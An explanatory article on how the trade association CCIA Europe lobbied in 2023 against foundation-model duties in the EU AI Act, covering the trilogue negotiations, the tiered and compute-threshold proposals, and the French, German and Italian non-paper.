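# CCIA Europe's lobbying against foundation-model rules in the EU AI Act, 2023

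## CCIA Europe and the dispute over foundation models

CCIA Europe is the Brussels office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association whose members include Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple. In late 2023, as the European Union settled the text of its Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the office lobbied for a law that would regulate risky uses of AI but place no special duties on foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The deal negotiators reached on 8 December 2023 instead placed some duties on developers of foundation models generally and heavier ones on developers of the most capable models.

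### The association and its resources

The parent association was founded in 1972, has its head office in Washington, and opened the Brussels office in 2010. CCIA's *FTC v. Amazon Brief Amici Curiae* (2023), a submission to a US court, states that the association's members employ more than 1.6 million people and invest more than $100 billion in research and development.

CCIA Europe's best-known members had the most at stake. Meyer (2023), in *A lot of people aren’t happy with Europe’s new AI Act*, listed Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple as members, and two months later Brussels Signal's *Not so smart* (2024) named X as a backer alongside Amazon and Google. Google and Meta were training large foundation models, so any rule aimed at the biggest models was likely to affect CCIA members. The membership also includes smaller firms that mostly build on or buy other companies' technology.

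Organisations that lobby the EU declare their spending in its Transparency Register. LobbyFacts' *Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA)*, a data card that draws on the register, lists a budget of €400,000 to €499,999 and four full-time lobbyists for 2018, with a warning that CCIA may have over-declared both. These figures predate the Commission's proposal of the AI Act by three years, so they are only a rough guide to what the office could spend in 2023.

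Even at the top of that range, CCIA's spending would be less than half of one per cent of the sector's total. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023), an analysis by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, put the tech industry's lobbying spending at €113 million a year across 651 companies and associations, up from €97 million two years earlier. The ten largest spenders, including Meta, Google, Apple and Amazon, spent €40 million of that. CCIA's members therefore spent far more on lobbying in Brussels than CCIA did, and its budget is a poor measure of the backing its position had.

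Two men spoke for CCIA Europe on the AI Act. Daniel Friedlaender, senior vice president and its head, signed its main letter to the negotiators. Boniface de Champris, the policy manager, provided most of the press quotes and had become senior policy manager by February 2024. Both appear in *AI Act Negotiations Result in Half-Baked EU Deal* (2023), CCIA Europe's press release on the December agreement.

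### The trilogue

The European Commission, the EU's executive, normally drafts the proposal for an EU law. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the governments of the 27 member states sit, each adopt their own version and must then agree on a single text. They do this in trilogues, closed meetings between a small team from each side, which the Commission also attends. Between trilogues, their staff work on the wording in technical meetings. Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* listed technical meetings on six dates between 16 November and 4 December 2023.

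Spain negotiated for all the member states in the second half of 2023 because it held the Council's rotating six-month presidency. Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and artificial intelligence, opened the press conference that announced the deal. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, represented Parliament as its two rapporteurs, the members who steer a bill through Parliament.

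Spain needed a negotiating mandate from the Committee of Permanent Representatives, made up of the member states' ambassadors in Brussels. Eight days before the final session, the presidency asked the ambassadors for a revised mandate in a note of 28 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Lobbyists could therefore try to change the text by persuading either the negotiators or the member states' governments. CCIA Europe addressed its October letter, *Asymmetric Regulation of Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* (2023), to the Spanish presidency and three members of Parliament, Benifei, Tudorache and Eva Maydell.

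The talks began on 14 June 2023, the same day that Parliament adopted its version. In a press release that day, *AI Act* (2023), CCIA Europe complained that Parliament had abandoned the Commission's approach. By July the negotiators had settled the less contentious parts, including the obligations of providers and users of high-risk systems, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023). The rules on foundation models remained unsettled into the autumn, and time was short because everyone wanted a law before the 2024 European elections. The fifth and last trilogue started on 6 December and lasted three days. It ended just before midnight on Friday 8 December, according to Access Now's *Human rights protections…with exceptions* (2023).

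### Three starting texts

Much of the dispute concerned the difference between a model and a system. A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, the term that replaced "foundation model" in the final Act, is the trained model itself, and a GPAI system is a product built on it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on the model GPT-4. The distinction matters because one company often trains the model and another sells the product, and legislators have to decide what each is responsible for.

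The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI systems according to their use. It banned a few uses, required risk mitigation and oversight for those it classed as high-risk, and left most alone. The German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU's AI Act* calls this design "horizontal" and "risk-based". CCIA Europe wanted a return to this text when it spoke of the "risk-based approach". The proposal came nineteen months before ChatGPT and barely mentioned general-purpose AI.

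The Council adopted its version of the AI Act in late 2022, adding Article 4b on general-purpose AI (GPAI) systems. The article covered systems that might become part of high-risk ones, and its rules applied from a system's conception to its use. The Council left the Commission to adjust the requirements later through implementing acts, secondary legislation in which national governments keep a say.

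Parliament went further up the supply chain. Its Article 28b put duties on foundation models before anyone had built them into a system, and it wrote those duties into the law itself. Inside Privacy (2023), a blog by the law firm Covington, set them out. A developer would have to:

- show, through design, testing and analysis, that it had identified and reduced the risks it could reasonably foresee, whether to people's health and safety, to their fundamental rights, to democracy and the rule of law, or to the environment;
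- examine whether its data sources were suitable and what biases they might contain;
- reach "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity, and meet sustainability standards;
- write technical documentation and intelligible instructions for companies building on the model;
- register the model in an EU database before releasing it.

If the model powered generative AI, the developer would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in its training data.

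Suppose a developer sells a model to a firm that uses it in hospital software to help doctors decide which patients to treat first, and that the software counts as high-risk. (CCIA Europe gave healthcare applications as an example of what the Act should cover.) The three texts divide the work differently.

| Starting text | What the model's developer owes | What the software firm owes |
|---|---|---|
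| Commission, 2021 | Nothing under the Act merely for having built the model | The full duties for a high-risk system |
| Council, 2022 (Article 4b) | Duties for a GPAI system that may go into high-risk products, in the form the Commission later specifies | The full duties for a high-risk system |
| Parliament, 2023 (Article 28b) | Risk reduction, data checks, documentation, registration and the rest, before any sale | The full duties for a high-risk system |

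The software firm's obligations are the same throughout the table. The dispute was over how much the law should also require of the upstream developer, which knows how it trained the model and what it tested. Under the Commission's text, the software firm would have to vouch for a product built on a model it had not developed. If the developer declined to explain the model, the firm's only remedy would be its contract with the developer.

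If the buyer were instead a company that writes greeting cards, the high-risk duties would disappear under the Commission's text. Under the Council's text, the developer's position would depend on whether its system might still be used in high-risk products elsewhere. Under Parliament's text, the developer would owe the same duties as before, because Article 28b contained model-level obligations, which apply whatever anyone later does with the model. CCIA Europe most wanted to keep these obligations out of the Act, but it did not regard the Council as an ally either. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2023), the press release for a joint industry statement of 29 September, described the positions of both Parliament and the member states as a "major departure" from the original design.

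In its November note to the ambassadors, the Spanish presidency argued for merging Articles 4b and 28b. It said the articles dealt with different parts of the supply chain but seemed to come from "the same concerns and objectives".

### The tiered approach

Article 28b applied to every foundation model, whether it came from a start-up or from Google. The presidency proposed tiered duties instead in a paper it circulated on 17 October, a week before the fourth trilogue. Euractiv's *AI Act* (2023) reported on the paper the next day and described the member states as "headed to" a tiered approach.

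European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) describes the proposal's three tiers. Transparency requirements for all foundation models would oblige developers to document the model and its training, test it against benchmarks, and record the results of their own red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). "Very capable" foundation models would face additional requirements, including red-teaming by vetted outsiders. The presidency would identify these models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The third tier was for GPAI systems in very wide use, with thresholds for the number of registered business or retail users.

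The forum, which represents European AI entrepreneurs, said it did not oppose tiers as such but rejected using compute to separate them. CCIA Europe, however, attacked the upper tiers in a letter sent two days after the presidency's paper. It called them "asymmetric" regulation, its term for rules that put heavier duties on a few large models or providers.

The letter did not stop the proposal. According to DLA Piper, the negotiators seemed close to agreeing on tiers at the trilogue of 24 October. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) describes a related part of the presidency's text, which would have covered the hospital case directly. A GPAI provider that licensed its system to a company that put it to a high-risk use would have had to specify the possible high-risk uses and give the company the information it needed to comply. Three member states, Germany, France and Italy, then stopped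 the proposal for a few weeks by refusing to accept tighter rules for foundation models. Bareis (2023) dates the resulting deadlock to 10 November.

The presidency tried to break the deadlock with a note on 28 November. By then the three tiers had become two. The lower tier covered all GPAI models, and the upper tier covered those with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. Under the draft, the law would presume that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, and that it had a significant effect on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. A developer whose model met either threshold would have two weeks to notify the Commission, and could then argue that the model was an exception. The Commission could revise both thresholds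 as the technology changed.

The hospital software firm stood to gain from the rules in the lower tier. Any GPAI developer would have to evaluate its model, keep technical documentation, and give companies building on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. It would also need a copyright policy, a public summary of its training content, and machine-readable marks on generated images, audio, video and text. Developers of models above the thresholds would also have to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure their models against attack. Developers in both tiers could show compliance by following a code of practice, which the Commission would help industry and others to draw up. A new AI Office inside the Commission would supervise the models.

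The draft was much lighter than Article 28b for most developers. It dropped the general duty to find and reduce foreseeable risks from the lower tier, and the presidency described the provisions as "only very limited obligations". But it still imposed obligations on models regardless of their use, with the heaviest falling on a few large developers. CCIA Europe opposed both features, and the two-tier structure remained in the December deal.

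### CCIA Europe's interventions

CCIA Europe made six main public interventions between September 2023 and February 2024. Two were joint statements with other trade associations. BSA, which represents software companies, signed both. Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023) names BSA among the September signatories, and BSA published the November statement on its own site.

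- 29 September 2023: CCIA Europe led a coalition of 15 associations that asked negotiators to regulate only high-risk applications of foundation models.
- 19 October 2023: Friedlaender wrote to the Spanish presidency and three members of Parliament to oppose asymmetric rules.
- 23 October 2023: the office publicised that letter in CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2023), a press release timed for the eve of the fourth trilogue.
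- 27 November 2023: CCIA and five other associations criticised the proposed criteria for "high impact" models in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023).
- 9 December 2023: CCIA Europe called the deal "half-baked" and warned that it could drive AI companies and talent out of Europe.
- 2 February 2024: CCIA Europe (2024) said that many rules in the final text remained unclear, and that much would now depend on how the EU implemented them.

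## The arguments against rules on models

CCIA Europe combined two arguments in these documents. The first was that the Act should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying models. The second was that duties on models should not fall more heavily on a few large ones. The first argument implies that there should be no model-level obligations, but someone who accepted only the second could support Parliament's Article 28b, which treated all foundation models alike.

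### Regulating uses instead of models

The coalition's statement of 29 September, *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023), is about a page long and consists mostly of requests. The reasoning behind them is clearer in CCIA Europe's press releases and in the statement of six associations that BSA published on 27 November. The associations assumed that risk arises when someone uses a model, that rules about a technology quickly become outdated, and that downstream providers (companies that build products on someone else's model) can meet their own duties if the developer shares enough information. France, Germany and Italy made similar arguments that November.

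The first assumption fits the greeting-card company and the hospital software firm well. Both might buy the same model, but only hospital patients could die from its mistakes. Google made this case at greater length that October in an informal position paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023). It argued that a model's safety, quality and effect on fundamental rights depend on the specific application.

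Critics replied that some harms occur before there is any application. Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) made this objection in a policy brief, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”*. More than 50 people and institutions signed it, according to the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation whose staff helped lead the work. Developers may have scraped people's images without consent to train the model. The model may also have memorised phone numbers and medical documents, which it can then reproduce in any product. On this view, a greeting-card company and a hospital using the same model face the same risk of leaking data, and only the developer can fix it.

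The September signatories answered part of this by listing the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, among the laws that the AI Act should not duplicate. That law covers unlawful scraping of personal data. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French model developer Mistral AI, gave a more general answer in TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*. He said that regulation "should target applications, not infrastructure", because only such rules could be enforced and only they would keep US companies from capturing the regulator.

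Neither reply addresses dangerous capabilities, and Google's paper weakens its own argument on this point. In arguing that the number of users is a poor measure of risk, Google wrote that "it is the a priori presence of harmful capabilities that drive risks". A capability that exists before anyone uses the model is a property of the model. The assumption that risk arises in use therefore holds for hiring software or medical triage, which the Commission had in mind in 2021, but not for everything a foundation model can do.

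In a press release issued the same day as its September statement, CCIA Europe claimed that rules on technology date quickly, warning that strict requirements for "cutting-edge technology as such" would produce a law that "cannot stand the test of time". The statement itself does not include this claim and only calls the original approach "technology-neutral". In June, CCIA Europe had also warned against singling out innovative systems merely because they attracted media attention.

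The Act's history counts against this claim, because it was the text about uses that became outdated. Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* recounts that the Commission wrote its 2021 proposal mostly with narrow models in mind, such as those that classify images, and that foundation models then forced legislators to reconsider who should be responsible for what. The underlying difficulty, which Gebru and colleagues had pointed out, is that no single body can foresee every use of a model that people can adapt to almost anything. A list of risky uses needs updating when new uses appear, just as a rule about models does when models change, and it would be hard to show that either is easier to maintain.

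The last assumption was that information from developers would be enough for the companies using their models. The six associations asked for a formal mechanism through which developers would tell these companies about their models' capabilities and limitations. If binding, this mechanism would itself have imposed a duty on model developers. But critics doubted it would be enough. According to Gebru and colleagues, downstream firms usually cannot examine a model's training data or the gaps in its testing. The Mozilla Foundation added that small companies might have to fix flaws built into a model from the start, and that they would sometimes be unable to.

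Suppose a hospital software firm learns from the developer of a foundation model that the model ranks patients less accurately when their notes are in Romanian. The firm can add a warning, stay out of Romania or look for another supplier, but it cannot retrain the model. Its contract may not help much either. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, called it "myopic" to put every burden on application developers, since model providers often have the bargaining power to shape the contract.

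Iverna McGowan, who ran the Europe office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, accepted part of the industry's case. In an Associated Press story that Newsday carried in December 2023, she said that regulating foundation models "goes against the logic of the entire law". But she still wanted rules for them, because without rules "down the food chain there's no accountability" when other companies build services on a model. Kutterer disputes that regulating the models goes against the law's logic. Systemic risks do not belong to any single use, so in her view a category for them widens the risk-based approach without departing from it.

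The September coalition also wanted developers to be able to forbid high-risk uses or limit their liability for what third parties do. This is reasonable where a customer breaks the terms of a licence, since a developer with thousands of customers cannot watch them all, but much less so where the harm comes from a flaw in the model. The Council of the EU's 2022 text already exempted developers who excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions and had no good reason to expect misuse. Gebru and colleagues called this exemption a "dangerous loophole". A footnote in the Council's draft of 28 November would have narrowed it by requiring providers that wanted to exclude high-risk uses to block them by technical means as well, for instance by making the system refuse certain prompts.

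Stanford CRFM estimated the extra cost of the disclosures it proposed for all foundation models and judged it "minimal" for nearly every item in the transparency report. The exceptions were data sources, the summary of the data, and risks and their mitigation, each of which it put at "some cost". The estimate excluded the cost of lawyers, and the researchers admitted that they could not confidently estimate the cost of the duties they proposed for high-impact models. Google was more worried about exposing security weaknesses and trade secrets than about cost. It warned that publishing the results of red-teaming could reveal both, and offered to disclose its methods instead.

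The six associations also objected to new copyright duties. Article 4 of the EU's Copyright Directive already allows text and data mining unless the rightsholder opts out, and the associations thought further rules "out of place" in a law about health, safety and fundamental rights. They also complained that nobody had assessed the effects of these late additions or consulted on them. The copyright policy in the draft of 28 November mostly built on the existing opt-out, but the public summary of training content went further. A novelist who has opted out cannot easily enforce that choice without knowing whether a developer trained a model on her novel, and the associations did not explain how she could find this out under existing law.

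### Asymmetric regulation

In a letter of 19 October, Friedlaender repeated the case for regulating uses but mostly argued against thresholds. One of the letter's seven points compared the AI Act with the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA's heaviest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Point in CCIA Europe's letter | Evidence given |
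|---|---|
| Safety requirements should apply to all; a small company can cause huge damage, and large ones have built-in reasons to be careful | The General Product Safety Regulation as a precedent; nothing on incentives |
| Smaller models and companies can have as much impact as large ones, and risk does not correlate with provider size | "Clear examples", without naming any |
| Limits on compute or users would be a "glass ceiling" for European firms and a "penalty for success" | None |
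| The DSA's dividing line, debated for 18 months, left out risky services | The regrets of "several" member states; no names of states or services |
| Asymmetric rules would be outdated "within a few years, if not months" | A general remark on how much the market had changed in a year |
| A focus on uses is more future-proof | A statement that this is "already acknowledged" |
| Asymmetry would prevent international alignment | The White House's voluntary AI commitments and unspecified moves abroad |

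Two-page lobbying letters rarely contain much data, and a claim without a citation can still be true. Google's paper gave some support to the point about small models. It mentioned LLaMA and Mistral 7B as small models with surprisingly strong performance, and described distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the behaviour of a larger one. These examples show that small models can be capable, but Google did not show that any had caused serious harm.

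CCIA Europe's remark about provider size was largely beside the point, because the presidency's two tests were based on compute and user numbers, not company size. CCIA Europe was probably right about size itself, though. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concluded that generic thresholds for developers, as opposed to models, seem "generally undesirable".

The larger difficulty is that the letter's arguments do not support the outcome CCIA Europe wanted. If a small model can be as dangerous as a large one, lawmakers could respond by regulating both. Friedlaender's comparison with product safety suggests this, since he wrote that appropriate requirements "should apply to all". Parliament's Article 28b came close to doing so. The glass ceiling argument counts against regulating both, because a start-up that would struggle with heavy duties once it grew would struggle more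 if it had them from the first day. Only having no model-level obligations would satisfy both complaints, and to justify that, CCIA Europe needed the separate argument that risk lies in how models are used.

CCIA Europe's allies were more flexible. In its November statement, BSA asked that any measure of a "high impact" model rest on scientific consensus and that industry help to shape any obligations. Google said that if the law had to have an extra tier, performance tests should define it, and compared them to crash tests for cars. That comparison conflicts with the view that only use matters, because manufacturers crash-test cars without knowing where buyers will drive them. But some thirty other industry bodies wrote, according to Agence Europe, that the concept of a high-impact model "cannot be measured and is not future-proof".

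The glass ceiling argument is economically plausible because any threshold gives a firm just below it a reason to stay there. But not all smaller European companies shared this fear. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance asked for thresholds based on computing power, end users and business users in *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, published days before the final trilogue. The alliance expected large providers to push compliance onto their smaller customers if the law did not regulate those providers. Gulf News reported in October that the negotiators also aimed to spare start-ups.

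The letter could have made a stronger case with its DSA comparison. Euronews (2025) reported that the messaging service Telegram was still below 45 million users, according to the Belgian regulator that supervises it, and so escaped the strictest duties. A threshold can also catch a service late. The European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026) announced that WhatsApp had come under those duties because its Channels feature had reached the threshold. Such cases are grounds for a lower threshold or for letting the regulator consider other factors, as the AI Act drafts did, but they are weak grounds for having no upper tier.

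The prediction about international alignment proved wrong almost immediately. Eleven days after the letter, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls the order the "first living example of a compute threshold". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) found the same approach in a draft Chinese law and in the work of the UK's AI Security Institute. President Trump later revoked the US order, so the EU lost its most important counterpart, but by then size thresholds were not unique to Europe.

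### The thresholds in numbers

A model's training compute is roughly six times the number of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the model.

Take two models, one with 70 billion parameters and one with 405 billion, and train each on 15 trillion tokens:

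- 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

| | 70 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with 10²⁶ (draft of 28 November) | 6% of the threshold | 36% of the threshold |
| Compared with 10²⁵ (final Act) | 63% of the threshold | 3.6 times the threshold |
| Upper tier under the November draft? | Only with 10,000 business users or a decision by the regulator | Only with 10,000 business users or a decision by the regulator |
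| Upper tier under the final Act? | Only if the Commission finds equivalent capabilities or impact | Yes, unless the developer rebuts the presumption |

Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ determined whether the additional duties for systemic risk would apply to the larger model. For models trained on 15 trillion tokens, the November threshold would have covered those with more than about 1.1 trillion parameters, and the final one covers those with more than about 111 billion.

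CCIA Europe's complaint about haste looks fair when applied to the compute threshold. Kutterer reports that negotiators considered figures from 10²¹ to 10²⁶, a 100,000-fold range, and that the idea of using compute came up late in the process. Ten days before the deal, the presidency's draft still used 10²⁶.

The example also shows where a glass ceiling might form. The developer of the smaller model could cross 10²⁵ without enlarging it, by training it on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. A firm that wanted to avoid the extra duties might stop at 23 trillion. But firms training at this scale already have a great deal of money, so the compute threshold was unlikely to affect a typical start-up.

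The user threshold was a more serious risk for small firms. Under the November draft, a company with a modest model could have entered the upper tier by signing up 10,000 business customers in the EU. In October, according to Techzine's *AI Act takes shape*, negotiators had also considered 45 million end users, the DSA's figure, as an alternative test for GPAI systems. The final Act kept the 10,000 business users only as one criterion the Commission may consider when it designates a model.

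### Whether compute tracks risk

The case for a compute threshold does not depend on compute being a perfect measure. ORCG's *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, a research note written during the negotiations, recommended the threshold because compute helps to predict capability and because regulators can measure and verify it. Developers can also estimate a model's compute before training it, whereas they often discover what it can do only afterwards, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation* points out. Stanford's researchers preferred to use demonstrated impact on society, which nobody can observe until the model is in use. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) notes that the final Act adopted compute.

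Later work partly supports CCIA Europe's doubts about training compute as a measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* found that compute has limited power to predict risk, partly because it does not reflect how people distribute and adopt a model. The report advised against using compute alone but described it as a possible cheap first filter. Verification has also progressed more slowly than ORCG hoped. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical mechanism for checking the figures that developers report.

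*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the kind of example that the October letter lacks. It argues that ESM3, a biology model, poses systemic risk even though it was trained with about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU threshold and less than a sixth of the compute used for the 70-billion-parameter model above. The paper recommends that the Commission put ESM3 in the upper tier, using its power to designate models below the threshold, rather than that the EU drop the tier.

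A newer problem is that training compute excludes the computing power a model uses after training. Developers can improve a model's answers by giving it more computing power during inference, when it responds to a question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below the threshold might then match models above it. When the paper appeared, many such techniques stopped helping beyond a certain point, though it describes rapid progress in overcoming these limits. The training compute of the 70-billion-parameter model would still be 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, however much computing power its users used for each answer.

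CCIA Europe predicted that the threshold would date quickly. By February 2025, sixteen months after the letter, around 20 models appeared to exceed 10²⁵, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). That is a lot for a category meant to capture the most advanced models. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, a standard that *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) treats as essential to the classification. This standard rises with each new generation of models while the threshold stays the same, so an ageing model can exceed 10²⁵ without being near the frontier.

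The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the law. It had not done so by September 2026, when *Beyond Training* (2026) listed the threshold as still in force and "silent" on inference. So CCIA Europe was roughly right about how quickly a fixed number would lose precision. But it had predicted this of "any asymmetric regulation", and the two tiers were still in effect almost three years later.

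## The French, German and Italian proposal and CCIA Europe's response

France, Germany and Italy broke with the tiered approach in November 2023, just after Parliament had accepted it. Kohn and van Neerven (2023) report in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* that Parliament gave up its plan for identical duties on all foundation models after the trilogue of 24 October. On 5 November the Spanish presidency circulated a draft under which developers of the most powerful models would register them in an EU database, assess their systemic risks and undergo audits. The Council wanted the Commission to define "most powerful" within 18 months of the Act taking effect, while Parliament wanted the definition in the Act itself.

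Four days later, the three governments opposed any rules for foundation models at the Council's working party on telecommunications, a committee of national officials. Parliament's negotiators then reportedly ended a meeting with the Council two hours early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member of Parliament Axel Voss, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that when he left the room that Friday he would have put the law's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%". By the following Wednesday he had raised his estimate to 50%.

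France's position had changed the most. While holding the Council presidency in the first half of 2022, it had drafted duties for general-purpose AI that might be used in high-risk products.

### The non-paper

The governments circulated their alternative on 18 November in a non-paper, an informal document that sets out a negotiating position, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. In the non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, Italy, France and Germany argued that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such". They accepted rules for GPAI systems but wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. They also opposed a two-tier approach for these models, without giving a specific reason.

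The mandatory part was a model card, which every developer would have to make available for each foundation model. The card would describe how the model works, what it can do and its limits. The governments suggested that cards follow existing industry practice and cover the number of parameters, intended uses, results of bias studies, and red-teaming for security.

A European governance body could help write guidelines and check the model cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the body would make suspected violations public. There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements during an observation period and did not correct the problem, the EU could set up a sanctions system, but only after analysing the failures and assessing the impact of penalties.

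In the earlier example, a hospital software firm uses a supplier's model that ranks patients less accurately when their notes are in Romanian. If the supplier had tested for this, the result would belong on the model card. If the supplier left it out, the firm could complain and the authority would publish the suspected omission, which might embarrass the supplier into correcting the card. But the supplier would face no fine, and the firm would still have to meet all the obligations for a high-risk system.

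In *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Jascha Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement. He dismissed the proposal as "lofty ethical principles" that nobody outside the company would check. This is a little unfair, since the governments provided for a body that could check model cards, though they did not require it to. His objection about sanctions holds at least for the initial period.

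### CCIA Europe's position

No known statement by CCIA Europe mentions the non-paper. The association signed the joint statement of 27 November, nine days after the non-paper, but that text names no government. Its signatories asked for a "co-regulatory process" in which companies and experts would help shape the Act's governance. CCIA Europe did not mention the three governments in its press release on the December deal either.

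Other trade associations were more open about the three governments' joint position. DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), a joint statement with national associations on 23 November, supported "recent moves by Member States". A week later the German AI Association (2023) referred to the joint position by name, though it welcomed only the effort to reconcile that position with Parliament's. CCIA Europe may have kept quiet because a group best known for its American members could add little to a case about European champions, but this is a guess.

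| Question | The three governments | CCIA Europe |
|---|---|---|
| What should the Act regulate? | Applications of AI | High-risk uses of AI |
| Should the largest models have extra duties? | No | No |
| What must every model developer do? | Make a model card available | Share essential information with companies that use the model |
| Who would oversee developers? | A governance body that could check cards and would publish suspected violations | No specific body; a "co-regulatory process" |
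| Would there be sanctions? | None at first, possibly later | No stated position on the proposal |
| Should the Act add copyright duties? | Not mentioned | No |

The first two rows contain CCIA Europe's main demands, so the non-paper was much closer to the association's position than either Parliament's text or the presidency's. The clearest difference was the model card. It was a light obligation, but it applied at the model level, because a developer would owe it even if all its customers used the model for low-risk purposes.

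CCIA Europe had left some room for such a duty. In *AI Foundation Models* (2023), a September explainer for policymakers, it asked for "balanced, implementable rules for foundation models" but insisted that rules should focus on high-risk uses. That autumn, its parent association's policy blog, the Disruptive Competition Project, went further in *Why the EU needs to think BIG* (2023), calling for rules "applicable to all" and warning against leaving lesser-known models without oversight. Requiring a model card for every foundation model meets that demand better than creating a separate tier of rules for a few.

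CCIA's members could still have objected to the contents of the model card. In October, Google had opposed publishing the results of red-teaming, one of the items the governments had in mind for the card. CCIA Europe also wanted to keep an exemption for developers that prohibit high-risk uses, but the governments offered no exemption from model cards.

The two sides also wanted to help different companies. The governments wanted "European players" to emerge and digital markets to become more contestable, meaning easier for newcomers to enter. CCIA's largest members were the companies those newcomers would have to challenge. The blog cited Mistral and Aleph Alpha, a German model developer, as proof that Europe already had a thriving industry, and argued that the EU therefore had no reason to treat large foreign companies differently.

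### Who influenced the governments

The best-documented influence on France and Germany came from their own AI companies. Cédric O, President Macron's digital minister until 2022, part-owned and advised Mistral. In June 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 executives warned that Parliament's text would regulate foundation models too heavily. In October he said the Act could "kill" Mistral. According to TIME, O and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, sat on the committee that advised the French government on generative AI.

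*Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) describes Cédric O as leading Mistral's lobbying. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, criticised O's role. He argued that former officeholders should stay out of political work on their old portfolios.

Aleph Alpha had similar access in Berlin. In October its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said on a panel with Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, that Europe should regulate use cases "but foundational technology not at all". Habeck warned at the same event that very large companies could cope with an overly strict Act but smaller ones such as Aleph Alpha might struggle. He later joined the company's press conference on its $500 million funding round. The state of Baden-Württemberg already used Aleph Alpha's technology in its administration.

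None of this proves that the companies changed the governments' minds. France and Germany already wanted a domestic AI industry and were funding one. Macron had announced €500 million for AI "champions" in June, and Germany planned to nearly double its public funding for AI research. In late October, the French, German and Italian economy ministers met in Rome and promised to reduce "unnecessary administrative burdens", a phrase that reappears in the non-paper. The companies gave ministers concrete examples to support a policy they already favoured. Bruno Le Maire, the French finance minister, cited Mistral as an example at the UK's AI Safety Summit in early November, when he said "before regulating, we must innovate".

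It is unclear why governments that wanted to protect European start-ups opposed the second tier. Kohn and van Neerven note that it would have applied mainly to leading providers, most of them non-European. Removing it would have given Google and Meta more immediate relief than Mistral. The governments may have expected their own companies to grow into the second tier, which is CCIA Europe's glass ceiling argument, but they did not say so in the non-paper.

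CCIA Europe could have supplied the argument for regulating applications, but the resemblance is weak evidence that it did, because others had already made the same argument. *Byte by byte*, an investigation that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory published in November, quotes minutes of a March 2023 meeting at which Microsoft made it to the Commission. OpenAI had made it before releasing ChatGPT. Papers that the group obtained from the Swedish government show that Google, Microsoft and Meta also lobbied member states directly, and that Meta sent a 134-page table of proposed amendments. CCIA Europe had not addressed its October letter to the French, German or Italian governments.

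Not all the large companies shared CCIA Europe's position either. In September, Google told member states that the law should cover "only the most capable foundation models", and only in high-risk uses. Microsoft took a similar position on the most capable models in a paper dated 13 October. Both companies were asking for a narrow form of the asymmetric rules that CCIA Europe rejected a few days after Microsoft's paper.

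### Counting meetings

Corporate Europe Observatory also counted the meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Of the 97 meetings, 84 (87 per cent) were with companies and trade associations, 12 were with civil society groups and one was with academics. Google had ten meetings with commissioners and their personal staff.

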